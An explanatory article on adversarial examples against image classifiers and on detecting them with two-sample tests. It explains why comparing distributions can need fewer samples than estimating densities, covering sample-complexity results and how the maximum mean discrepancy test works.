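# Why comparing two distributions may be easier than estimating a density, and how adversarial defence uses the idea

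## Adversarial examples, densities and two-sample tests

Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer, even when a person would notice nothing wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences since about 2013. Some defences rely on a statistical model of ordinary, untampered data. Others compare a batch of incoming inputs with a set known to be clean and test whether both could have come from the same source. People who build the second kind argue that comparing the two sets is easier than modelling the data. Whether they are right depends partly on statistics and partly on what an attacker can do.

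### What an attacker may do

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

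That 0.007 is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers most often cap the change to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Researchers can also cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). Given a clean input x with correct label c and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a perturbation ζ that maximises the classifier's loss L(f(x + ζ), c), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ ε.

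Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budget caps the attacker's changes to keep the true class the same. Without it, the attacker could swap the panda for a real gibbon, and the problem would be meaningless. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such a cap, but they argue for keeping it because a defence that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

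To explain why such small changes are enough, Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the total by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The shift in the total therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.1, the total moves by almost 10.

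The fast gradient sign method applies the same recipe to neural networks, which are close enough to linear for it to work. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and steps by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random starting point, and AutoAttack combines four attacks into one benchmark. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8/255. An ordinary classifier there gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The best defence on the list gets 73.71% of attacked images right.

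The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. This assumption, known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle, still allows small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

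An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. If the defence is a detector in front of a classifier, the attacker looks for an input that passes the detector and still makes the classifier err. This is a much harder test than standard attacks with default settings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations. A high detection rate against an attacker who does not know about the detector is therefore weak evidence of security.

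### Samples and densities

Ordinary inputs, such as the photographs people upload to a service, come from some distribution. A defender can observe only a finite sample from that distribution. CIFAR-10, for example, supplies 50,000 training images.

A density is a function defined over all possible inputs, including those nobody has collected, and its integral over a region is the probability that an input falls there. A defender who knew the density of clean photographs could use it to check how plausible a single new image is.

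Estimating the density from the sample is the hard part. In one dimension, a histogram of 50,000 people's heights approximates the density quite well. The same method fails on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values. Even with only two bins per value, dark and bright, the histogram has 2^3072 cells, a number 925 digits long, so 50,000 images leave practically every cell empty. Estimating a density for images therefore requires assumptions about its smoothness or structure, and today that usually means training a large generative model.

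A distributional discrepancy contains much less information than a density, since it is a single number measuring how far apart two distributions are. Suppose clean images land in a certain region of input space 30% of the time, attacked images land there 90% of the time, and no other region shows a wider gap. The total variation distance, one such discrepancy, is then 0.6. Anyone who knew both densities could calculate this distance, but the distance alone is not enough to reconstruct either density. This suggests that comparing two distributions may be easier than estimating their densities, although a single number can also be hard to estimate.

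### The two-sample test

A two-sample test uses the discrepancy between two samples to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a test is used to detect adversarial examples. The defender keeps a reference set X of clean examples and collects a batch Y of incoming queries. The null hypothesis is that the queries follow the same distribution as the clean data. The defender computes a statistic T(X, Y), which tends to be larger when the two sets differ, and rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold.

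The threshold must reflect how much two sets would differ by chance, which a permutation test can estimate. In a toy example, each image has one brightness value. The reference images score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the queries score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, which is 4. If all eight came from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "query" would be arbitrary, so all 70 ways of assigning four images to each group would be equally likely. Only the actual split and the one with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 4, so chance would produce this result about 3% of the time. A defender who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would therefore reject the null hypothesis. Real batches have too many splits to list, so the defender reshuffles the labels at random many times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the reshuffled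 statistics exceed.

That 5% is the false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, which is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. Test power is the probability of reporting a difference when there is one. Reshuffling controls the false-alarm rate for any statistic the defender picks, as long as clean queries behave like fresh draws from the reference distribution, but it does not guarantee high power. In the toy case, queries scoring 0, 1, 5 and 6 would have the same average as the reference images, so a comparison of averages would miss the difference however many such queries there were.

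Power also depends on sample size. Zhou and colleagues measured this for a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic computed from average similarities within and between the two sets. The test detected the attack about 91% of the time with 100 adversarial images in the batch, and about 59% of the time with 20.

The test applies to the batch as a whole, so a rejection does not identify which images someone tampered with. Nor does a rejection establish that there was an attack, because the null hypothesis is only that the distributions are equal. Zhou and colleagues point out that a harmless change in the incoming data can also trigger a rejection if it alters what the statistic measures.

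### Three kinds of defence

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against the classifier while it learns and train it on the attacked inputs with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut one type of network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method can require a lot of data. The leading entry on RobustBench used 300 million additional synthetic images.

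Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and fit a generative model to clean data. Detection methods flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability. Adversarial purification passes every input through the model before classification, aiming to remove the adversarial perturbation and bring the input closer to typical clean data.

Statistical adversarial detection applies the two-sample test to incoming batches. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions and that a well-built MMD test can tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues envision using such a test to monitor a stream of queries. When a batch fails, the operator can send it to a human or switch on another defence.

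### The claim, and what "easier" might mean

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) claim that comparison is the easier task in *One Stone, Two Birds*. The paper introduces Distributional-discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense (DAD), which uses MMD both to detect attacked batches and to train a denoiser that cleans them. An earlier version, *DDAD* (2025), contrasts this approach with purification methods that rely on density estimation, and calls learning a discrepancy "a simpler and more feasible task", especially on large datasets such as ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It adds that even powerful generative models may estimate the density inaccurately.

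As empirical support, they cite DAD's higher accuracy on ImageNet-1K than two purification methods built on density models. This evidence is relevant but indirect. Complete defences differ in many ways, and DAD trains on adversarial examples, which a generative model of clean data does not require. Its higher accuracy could therefore have causes other than an easier statistical task.

Zhang and colleagues base their theory on the L1 divergence, which is twice the total variation distance. In practice they switch to MMD, because finite samples approximate the L1 divergence poorly, particularly in high dimension. So the claim can only be that particular discrepancies are easy to estimate.

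"Simpler and more feasible" could also mean several different things, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

Comparing two distributions could be easier than estimating a density in the sense that it takes fewer samples. Statisticians study this by proving how fast the error of the best possible procedure shrinks as data accumulates, which an accuracy table cannot establish. The number of examples needed to build a defence is also separate from the number of queries needed for each decision, and a method could need few of one but many of the other. A trained density model can score one image at a time, whereas DAD waits for a batch, and Zhang and colleagues found its performance stable only once the batch size exceeded 100.

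"Easier" could mean less computation. Zhang and colleagues treat this separately from the claim about simplicity, and report that fitting their MMD statistic usually takes under a minute on CIFAR-10. That time excludes training the classifier whose late-layer values, called semantic features, go into the statistic. Purification methods often start from a pre-trained generative model, so a fair comparison would have to count pre-training for both methods or for neither.

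"Easier" could also mean that a smaller model is enough. A detector only needs to capture what separates clean images from attacked ones, whereas a generative model has to capture everything about clean images, including background texture. This sounds plausible, and one could check it by comparing parameter counts at equal performance. But a small model may still need a lot of data, and a test that needs little computing may have little power. An MMD test with a plain Gaussian kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are, needs no trained network and very little computing. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers tried the MMD test on adversarial images and it failed to detect them, partly because of the Gaussian kernel's limits.

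## Why comparing two distributions can take fewer samples than estimating one

In a 1998 book, Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (Liu, Yamada and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this advice with the support vector machine, a classifier Vapnik helped develop. One could separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs by estimating the density of each class and checking which is higher at each new photograph. A support vector machine learns only the boundary between the classes, which is all that classification requires.

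Comparing a batch of queries directly with clean data follows the same advice. The advice is not quantitative, but statisticians have worked out how much data comparison and estimation each require for several families of distributions.

### Errors in two estimates and in their difference

Suppose the true densities of two distributions at some point are 0.50 and 0.48, and a statistician estimates each with an error of at most 0.01. Each estimate is within about 2% of the true density. The true difference is 0.02, but the estimated difference can be anything from 0 to 0.04, so it may be wrong by up to 100%.

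Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2012) make this argument in *Density-Difference Estimation* against estimating two densities separately and then subtracting. They add that the errors tend to go in one direction, because good density estimators smooth the data, and smoothing also flattens the difference between the two densities.

To show the effect, they drew 200 samples from each of two Gaussian distributions whose centres were 0 to 0.8 apart. They then estimated the squared L2 distance, which is the squared difference between the densities, added up over the whole space. The two-step method used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and averages the curves. Its estimates of the distance were slightly too low over 100 repetitions in one dimension, and far too low in five dimensions.

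Their alternative fits a single function g directly to the difference f = p − p′ by minimizing the squared error ∫(g − f)², which expands into ∫g² − 2∫gf + ∫f². The first term involves no unknown density, and the last can be dropped because it does not depend on g. In the middle term, ∫gf is the average of g under p minus its average under p′, and sample averages approximate both. The fit therefore requires no estimate of either density. In the same experiment, this method still gave reasonably accurate distances in five dimensions.

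Other researchers estimate the ratio p/p′ instead of the difference. Liu and colleagues do this to find when a time series changes its behaviour, by comparing the data just before and just after each moment. They argue that the ratio is "substantially easier" to estimate because, like a distance, it contains less information than the two densities. For example, a ratio of 2 could come from densities of 0.4 and 0.2 or of 0.8 and 0.4.

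That conclusion doesn't follow from the argument alone. The ratio can become arbitrarily large where p′ is close to zero, so Liu and colleagues switch to a bounded version. Vapnik is also less optimistic in his later work. *Constructive Setting of the Density Ratio Estimation Problem and its Rigorous Solution* (Vapnik, Braga and Izmailov, 2013) starts from the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a value is at most x. Estimates of this function quickly become accurate as the sample grows. With the heights of 50,000 people, the observed curve has a more than 99.99% chance of lying within 0.01 of the true curve everywhere.

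The density is the slope of that curve, and slopes are much more sensitive to error. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the average density is 1, and a ripple in the curve with a height of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.01 changes the slope by up to 0.6. A problem is ill-posed when small errors in the input can cause large errors in the solution. Estimating a density ratio is also ill-posed, and Vapnik and colleagues describe its equation as more complicated than the density's, because sampling error enters on both sides.

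Sugiyama and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of their direct method that shrinks roughly like n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of samples, d the number of dimensions and α the smoothness of the difference. Density estimation has a rate of the same form. With α = 2, ten times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of 6.3 in one dimension, but only by a factor of 1.09 in 100 dimensions. The direct method can still be more accurate when the two densities share fine detail that cancels in the difference. But the large savings in samples come from two-sample testing, because a test only has to return a yes or a no, while the direct method has to estimate the difference at every point.

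### Estimating a mean and testing for one

Statisticians compare tasks by their sample complexity, the smallest number of samples with which some procedure succeeds on every distribution in a given family, usually with a probability of at least two thirds. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing tasks than for planning an experiment. In these formulas, ε is a statistical distance, unrelated to the attacker's perturbation budget.

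The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, where each observation is an unknown mean vector μ plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Estimating μ means finding it to within a distance ε, while testing means deciding whether μ is zero or has length at least ε.

The obvious estimate is the average of the n observations. Each coordinate of this average has an error with variance 1/n, so the squared errors of all d coordinates add up to about d/n. Bringing the total distance down to ε therefore takes about d/ε² observations. A lemma in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) shows that slightly more than 2d/ε² observations are enough to bring the squared error below ε²/2 with high probability.

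Testing takes only about √d/ε² samples. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2022), in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, average two separate sets of n observations and take the inner product of the two averages, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The expected result is the squared length of μ, so it is 0 if μ is zero and at least ε² otherwise. When μ is zero, the result has a standard deviation of √d/n. The two cases can be told apart once ε² is a few times √d/n, which happens when n is a few times √d/ε².

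With d = 10,000, a mean of length 1, and 1,000 observations in each set, the average of one set misses the true mean by about 3.2. That error is more than three times the length of the mean itself, so the average is useless as an estimate. But the inner product of the two averages is 1, give or take about 0.1, whereas it would be 0, give or take 0.1, if the mean were zero. The test can therefore detect a nonzero mean with far too few observations to estimate it.

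Comparing two distributions can take fewer samples because most of the errors cancel. The squared distance between an estimate and the truth is a sum of squared errors, which are all positive, so 10,000 coordinates contribute 10,000 times as much as one. In the inner product of two separate averages, each coordinate contributes the product of two independent errors, which is negative as often as it is positive. Most of these products cancel, so the sum of 10,000 of them is typically only 100 times as large as one. The averages must be separate because multiplying a single average by itself would bring back the squared errors.

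*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that no other test can improve on √d/ε² samples by more than a constant factor. But the saving depends on the data meeting the model's assumptions. In *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation*, Canonne, Wang and colleagues (2025) study data in which some observations are systematically missing, as when people with health problems decline to answer an insurer's survey. In their setting, the tester never sees the observations in some region, which make up a small fraction η of the total.

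If the tester knows which region is missing, √d samples are still enough. If not, the number of samples needed depends on the length of the smallest mean the test has to detect. For lengths well above η√log(1/η), the standard test works as before. For lengths between η and η√log(1/η), any test needs about d samples, as many as estimating the mean, because removing a well-chosen region can shift the average of the remaining data enough to hide the mean. Below η, no amount of data is enough. With 1% of the data missing, the middle range runs only from about 0.01 to 0.02, so the missing data makes only small means harder to detect.

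### Distributions over a list of outcomes

A Gaussian with known noise is an unusually simple case. Suppose instead that the data can take any of k values and the statistician knows nothing about their probabilities. Learning such a distribution to within ε takes about k/ε² samples, where ε is now measured in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. This is twice the total variation distance.

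Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, established how many samples it takes to decide whether two distributions over k possible outcomes are equal or at least ε apart. The number needed from each distribution is the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2)/ε². With a million possible outcomes and ε = 0.1, learning one distribution takes about 100 million samples, while comparing two takes about 215,000 from each.

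That is fewer samples than there are outcomes, so most outcomes never appear. The test uses outcomes that repeat. For an outcome that appears X times in one sample and Y times in the other, it computes ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y), then sums the results over all outcomes that appear. An outcome that appears once contributes 0. An outcome that appears twice contributes +1 if both appearances are in the same sample and −1 if there is one in each. When the two distributions are equal, both cases are equally likely and the total stays near 0. When they differ, some outcomes are more common in one sample than in the other, so repeats within a sample become more frequent than repeats across samples.

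A rough calculation shows how much the missing constant can matter. Suppose all million outcomes are about equally likely, but half are slightly more likely under one distribution and the rest are slightly more likely under the other, giving an L1 distance of 0.1. With 215,000 observations in each sample, about 60,000 outcomes appear exactly twice in the pooled data. Repeats within a sample then outnumber repeats across samples by about 150 on average, but chance alone produces imbalances of about 245, so 215,000 observations are not quite enough. With a million observations in each sample, which is still a hundredth of the 100 million for learning, the expected total is about three times its chance fluctuations.

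Chan and colleagues also note that their sample count applies only to telling exactly equal distributions from distributions that are far apart. Telling nearly equal distributions from distant ones in L1 distance takes about k/log k samples for a fixed ε, which is hardly fewer than learning the distributions takes. So detecting a difference can take fewer samples than measuring its size. This may matter to a defender, because clean queries seldom match the reference data exactly. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' switch from the L1 divergence to MMD. With the L2 distance, the number of samples needed to detect a difference is also enough to distinguish a small difference from one twice as large.

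### Smooth densities

Photographs don't come from a list of outcomes, but a statistician can make such a list if their density is smooth. A density of smoothness β has roughly β well-behaved derivatives, so it cannot change much over short distances. Suppose the data lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The statistician divides the cube into boxes, treats each box as an outcome, and counts the observations in it. Boxes with sides of about ε^(1/β) are small enough to reveal a difference of size ε, and it takes about ε^(−d/β) of them to fill the cube.

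Each box is now one of the k outcomes. Learning their probabilities takes k/ε² samples, as before. If no box is much more likely than the average, which holds when the density is bounded, testing takes only √k/ε² samples, without the k^(2/3) term. Substituting k = ε^(−d/β) gives ε^(−(2β+d)/β) samples for estimating a density and ε^(−(2β+d/2)/β) for testing whether two densities are equal.

This is only a sketch, but rigorous proofs give the same exponents. *Density estimation using the perceptron* (Gerber, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) states the classical result for estimation in an equivalent form, that the best achievable total variation error with n samples is about n^(−β/(2β+d)). For testing, Yuri Ingster found the rate in 1987 for comparing one set of one-dimensional samples with a known density. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) extended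 it to any number of dimensions and to comparing two sets of samples, with the difference measured in L2 distance.

With β = 2, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are 100,000 boxes. Estimating the density takes about 10 million samples, while testing takes about 32,000. The two formulas are the same except that testing has d/2 where estimation has d, so testing in ten dimensions takes about as many samples as estimating in five.

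The reason is again that errors average out. Suppose the statistician has 100,000 observations from each distribution, so each sample averages one observation per box across the 100,000 boxes. Many boxes are empty and others hold two or three. As an estimate of the density, each sample's histogram is off by a total variation distance of about 0.37, nearly four times the difference of 0.1 that the test is meant to detect.

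The test adds up (X − Y)² − X − Y over all the boxes, where X and Y are the two counts in a box. Subtracting X and Y removes the part of the squared difference that chance produces on average. The total is then the squared distance between the densities, multiplied by a constant, plus errors that are positive in some boxes and negative in others. If the difference of 0.1 is spread evenly over the boxes, the total is about 4,000. If the distributions are equal, it is about 0, give or take 900. The test can therefore be fairly decisive even when the histogram is almost all noise.

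This qualifies Vapnik's advice a little. The test begins with two density estimates, like the two-step method that did badly in Sugiyama and colleagues' experiment, but these estimates aren't tuned for accuracy. An accurate density estimate would use wider boxes to reduce the noise, and wider boxes would blur the difference that the test is meant to detect.

Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, noticed that the numbers of samples needed for testing and for estimation are related in the same way in several families of distributions. They write n_GoF (for "goodness of fit") for the number of samples needed to decide whether data follow a known distribution or one at least ε away from it in total variation. For smooth densities, comparing two unknown distributions takes about the same number, while estimation takes about ε² × n_GoF². In the example, n_GoF is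 31,623, its square is a billion, and multiplying by ε² = 0.01 gives 10 million. The Gaussian mean follows the same pattern. The formula doesn't always hold, though, and Gerber and Polyanskiy mention a later counterexample in which estimation takes far fewer samples than it would suggest.

### What a small batch costs

The counts so far assume two samples of equal size. A defender usually has many clean images but only a small batch of queries. For smooth densities, extra clean images do not make up for having too few queries. Both samples have to reach n_GoF, so the defender in the example still needs about 32,000 queries.

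A defender who also has examples of the attack can do better. Gerber and Polyanskiy study the problem of deciding which of two unknown distributions produced m new observations, given n samples from each distribution. Their motivating example is the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson. Physicists could simulate collisions with and without the particle but couldn't write down either density, and they had to decide which simulation matched the real data. In adversarial detection, the two distributions would be clean and attacked images, and the new observations would be a batch of queries.

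Constants aside, they proved that three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for smooth densities:

- m must be at least 1/ε²
- n must be at least n_GoF
- m × n must be at least n_GoF²

Even someone who knows both distributions exactly needs m to be at least 1/ε², because a frequency measured in m observations fluctuates by about 1/√m, and this has to be smaller than ε for the difference to show. There is also a minimum for n because smaller reference samples do not reveal how the two distributions differ. The condition on the product means that new observations can partly replace reference samples, and vice versa. The following example uses β = 2, d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

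| New observations (m) | Samples from each reference distribution (n) |
|---|---|
| fewer than 100 | no number is enough |
| 100 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 31,623 or more | 31,623 |

With 100 new observations, n has to be 10 million, the same number needed to estimate the densities. Gerber and Polyanskiy proved that no decision rule, however clever, can avoid this requirement. In the worst case, a method that uses the fewest possible new observations does no better than the obvious procedure of estimating both densities and counting how many new observations fall where one estimate exceeds the other. Comparing distributions takes fewer samples than estimating them only if the number of new observations is above that minimum.

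So a defender who wants to make decisions from small batches needs roughly as much data as density estimation requires. A single input is far below the 100 that this example would require even with perfect knowledge. Larger differences take fewer samples to detect. If the clean and attacked distributions were 0.5 apart in total variation, the minimum batch would fall from 100 to 4 and n_GoF to about 23, although at such small sizes the constants omitted from the formulas matter more than the formulas themselves.

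The test that achieves these numbers measures the squared distance from the new data to each of two reference samples and picks the nearer one. When m is small, either distance alone would be too noisy, mostly because the new data clump by chance. The clumping adds the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. An ordinary two-sample test has only one distance, so it cannot cancel this noise. Examples of the attack give the defender the second reference sample and so allow smaller batches, whereas extra clean images do not.

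This advantage depends on the queries coming from one of the two sampled distributions. Gerber and Polyanskiy show that the same conditions hold if the new data deviate from both by up to a small fraction of the distance between them. The guarantee does not cover attacks that differ substantially from everything in the defender's collection.

All these results concern the hardest distributions in a family, so the trade-off might never appear in practice. Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, looked for it in two tasks with real or realistic data, using tests built on neural networks. The tasks were detecting the Higgs boson and detecting computer-generated images hidden among CIFAR-10 photographs. In both, larger batches of new data reduced the number of training samples needed for the same error rate, and the relation was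 lopsided in the way the theory predicts. Their count of training samples includes those used to train the network, so it reflects what a practitioner would have to collect.

### High dimension

The examples with smooth densities used ten dimensions, and the exponents grow in proportion to d. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain why no test can avoid this growth. The central region of the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 1/4 and 3/4, makes up half of the space in one dimension but less than a millionth of it in 20 dimensions, so 50,000 evenly spread observations would most likely leave it empty. If two densities differ only inside that region, no statistic computed from those observations can reveal the difference.

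Earlier papers on two-sample tests had hardly mentioned this problem, and some had reported error rates that do not depend on the dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that those rates come from fixing one way the second distribution differs from the first, then letting the sample grow. The rate looks excellent for any single kind of difference, but in high dimension the possible differences vary enormously, and someone who knows neither distribution cannot say in advance which one to expect. The same caution applies to MMD, whose estimation error also shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. A defender with examples of an attack knows something about the difference, which may be a large part of why trained detectors work.

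Data may also have fewer effective dimensions than they appear to. Nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like static, so photographs probably occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the space of possible images. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that a suitable version of the box-counting test can take advantage of this, even when the lower dimension is unknown. But they focus on the case where both distributions lie on the same surface, and an adversarial perturbation may push an image off the surface that clean images lie on.

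For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with β = 2, the exponent is 1,538 for estimating the density and 770 for testing. At ε = 0.1, estimation takes 10^1538 samples and testing takes 10^770, which is fewer by a factor of 10^768 but still impossible to collect. Even if the two distributions were 0.5 apart, the formula for testing would give 2^770 samples, a number with 232 digits. Yet the MMD test that Zhou and colleagues measured usually detected an attack from 100 adversarial images. The rates for smooth densities cannot explain that result, because they describe the hardest difference to detect between any two such distributions in 3,072 dimensions. The explanation must be something more specific about the images, the attacks or the statistic.

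## How maximum mean discrepancy measures a difference, and when the test has power

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic behind that result, compares two distributions by comparing averages. If the distributions are identical, every function of the data has the same average under both, but if they differ, some function has a higher average under one than under the other. For images, the function could be the brightness, the squared brightness, or anything else a computer can calculate from pixel values. The MMD is the largest difference in averages across a permitted set of functions.

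The permitted functions have to be limited in size and also smooth. Multiplying a function by 1,000 multiplies its gap by 1,000, so without a limit on size there would be no largest gap. Without the smoothness requirement, a very jagged function could equal 1 at every point of one sample and 0 at every point of the other, even if both samples came from the same distribution. The kernel determines how smooth the functions have to be.

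### Two definitions of the same number

Choi and Kim (2026), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, give the standard definition for two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = max |E f(X) − E f(Y)| over all functions f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

Here X is a draw from P, Y is a draw from Q, and E stands for the average. The norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel and is larger for functions that are large or jagged. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2γ²)). It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and is close to 0 when they are more than a few times the bandwidth γ apart. With γ = 1, a function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.1 between points that are 0.1 apart.

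The second definition needs no search over functions:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is 0.

The definitions agree because the best function has an explicit form. The witness function at a point t is the average similarity between t and draws from P, minus the average similarity between t and draws from Q. It is positive where P puts more of its data and negative where Q does. The gap between its averages under P and Q equals both the second formula and the square of the function's norm. Dividing the function by its norm therefore gives a permitted function whose gap is the MMD.

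To estimate MMD² from samples, one replaces each expected similarity with an average over observed pairs:

estimate = (average of k over pairs within sample 1) + (average of k over pairs within sample 2) − 2 × (average of k over pairs across the samples)

The averages within each sample exclude each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. Without those terms the estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated samples approaches the true MMD². When the true value is 0, some estimates must therefore be negative.

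### The permutation test on four points

Suppose the first sample is {0, 1}, the second is {2, 3}, and γ = 1. The two points in each sample are 1 apart, so their similarity is exp(−1/2), or 0.607. The four pairs across the samples are 1, 2, 2 and 3 apart, and their similarities average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

The permutation test from the first section checks whether 0.77 is more than chance would produce by recomputing the estimate for other splits of the pooled points. The p-value is the share of splits, including the actual one, whose estimate is at least 0.77, and the test rejects if this share is at most 5%. With larger samples, the test uses random splits, usually 100 to 1,000.

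With only four points, we can list every split. There are six ways to choose which two points get the first label, but swapping the two groups doesn't change the estimate, so the six splits give only three values.

| Groups | Estimated MMD² |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The actual split gives the largest value, and so does the same split with the labels swapped, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. Moving the second sample to {1002, 1003} wouldn't lower it. With two points against two, the test can never reject at 5%, however different the distributions are. The smallest possible p-value is 10% with three against three and 3% with four against four. When the samples are unequal, swapping the labels doesn't give another split of the same sizes, so two queries against five clean references could in principle reach 1/21, just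 under 5%.

Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, stress that the false-alarm guarantee of a permutation test is exact at any sample size. The alternative, working out in theory how the estimate would vary by chance, is awkward for MMD. With large samples, the chance distribution is that of an infinite weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, whose weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data.

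Shuffling takes computing time, but the kernel values don't change when the labels do, so they can be computed once and reused. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, ran 200 shuffles on two samples of 2,000 points in 12 seconds, compared with 182 seconds for a simpler implementation. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, avoid shuffling by splitting each sample in half and using only similarities between the halves. Their statistic, divided by its estimated standard deviation, follows an ordinary bell curve in large samples, so the threshold comes from a standard table. The test is hundreds of times faster than one that uses shuffling, and they report that it loses power by a factor of about √2.

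### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

For some kernels, different distributions can have an MMD of 0. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, for example, the MMD is just the difference between the two means. It would be 0 in the toy case from the first section, where reference images with brightness 2, 3, 3 and 4 and queries with brightness 0, 1, 5 and 6 both average 3.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that its MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. With γ = 1, the estimate for those eight images is about 0.53, and of the 70 possible splits only the actual one and its swap reach that value. The p-value is therefore about 3%, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

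With a characteristic kernel, the power of the test tends to 100% as both samples grow, for any two fixed distributions that differ. This guarantee doesn't include the sample size needed to reach a given power. Two characteristic kernels can need very different amounts of data to detect the same difference, and for some kernels and differences the amount may be far more than anyone could collect.

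### Small estimation error and low power

The error in estimating MMD² shrinks like 1/√n, however many dimensions the data has. This is because MMD² combines averages of similarities between 0 and 1, and averages of bounded numbers converge at this rate. But many people took the rate to mean that MMD tests escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the amount of data needed as dimensions are added.

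Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions*, showed that this conclusion is wrong. The error in an estimate of MMD² can be very small and still be larger than the true MMD², in which case the test cannot distinguish the true value from 0.

They traced part of the confusion to how researchers had chosen their test cases. Suppose P is a Gaussian distribution centred at the origin and Q is a copy with a shifted centre. A shift of 1 in one dimension seems to extend naturally to either (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1) in d dimensions. The original paper on the MMD test used (1, 1, …, 1) and found that power hardly depended on dimension. A related paper used (1, 0, …, 0) and found that power fell fast as the dimension grew. Neither paper explained its choice.

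Reddi and colleagues proposed that a fair comparison across dimensions should hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, and it limits how well any test can tell the distributions apart. It is 1/2 for the shift (1, 0, …, 0) whatever the dimension d, but d/2 for the shift (1, 1, …, 1), so the second problem gets easier as dimensions are added.

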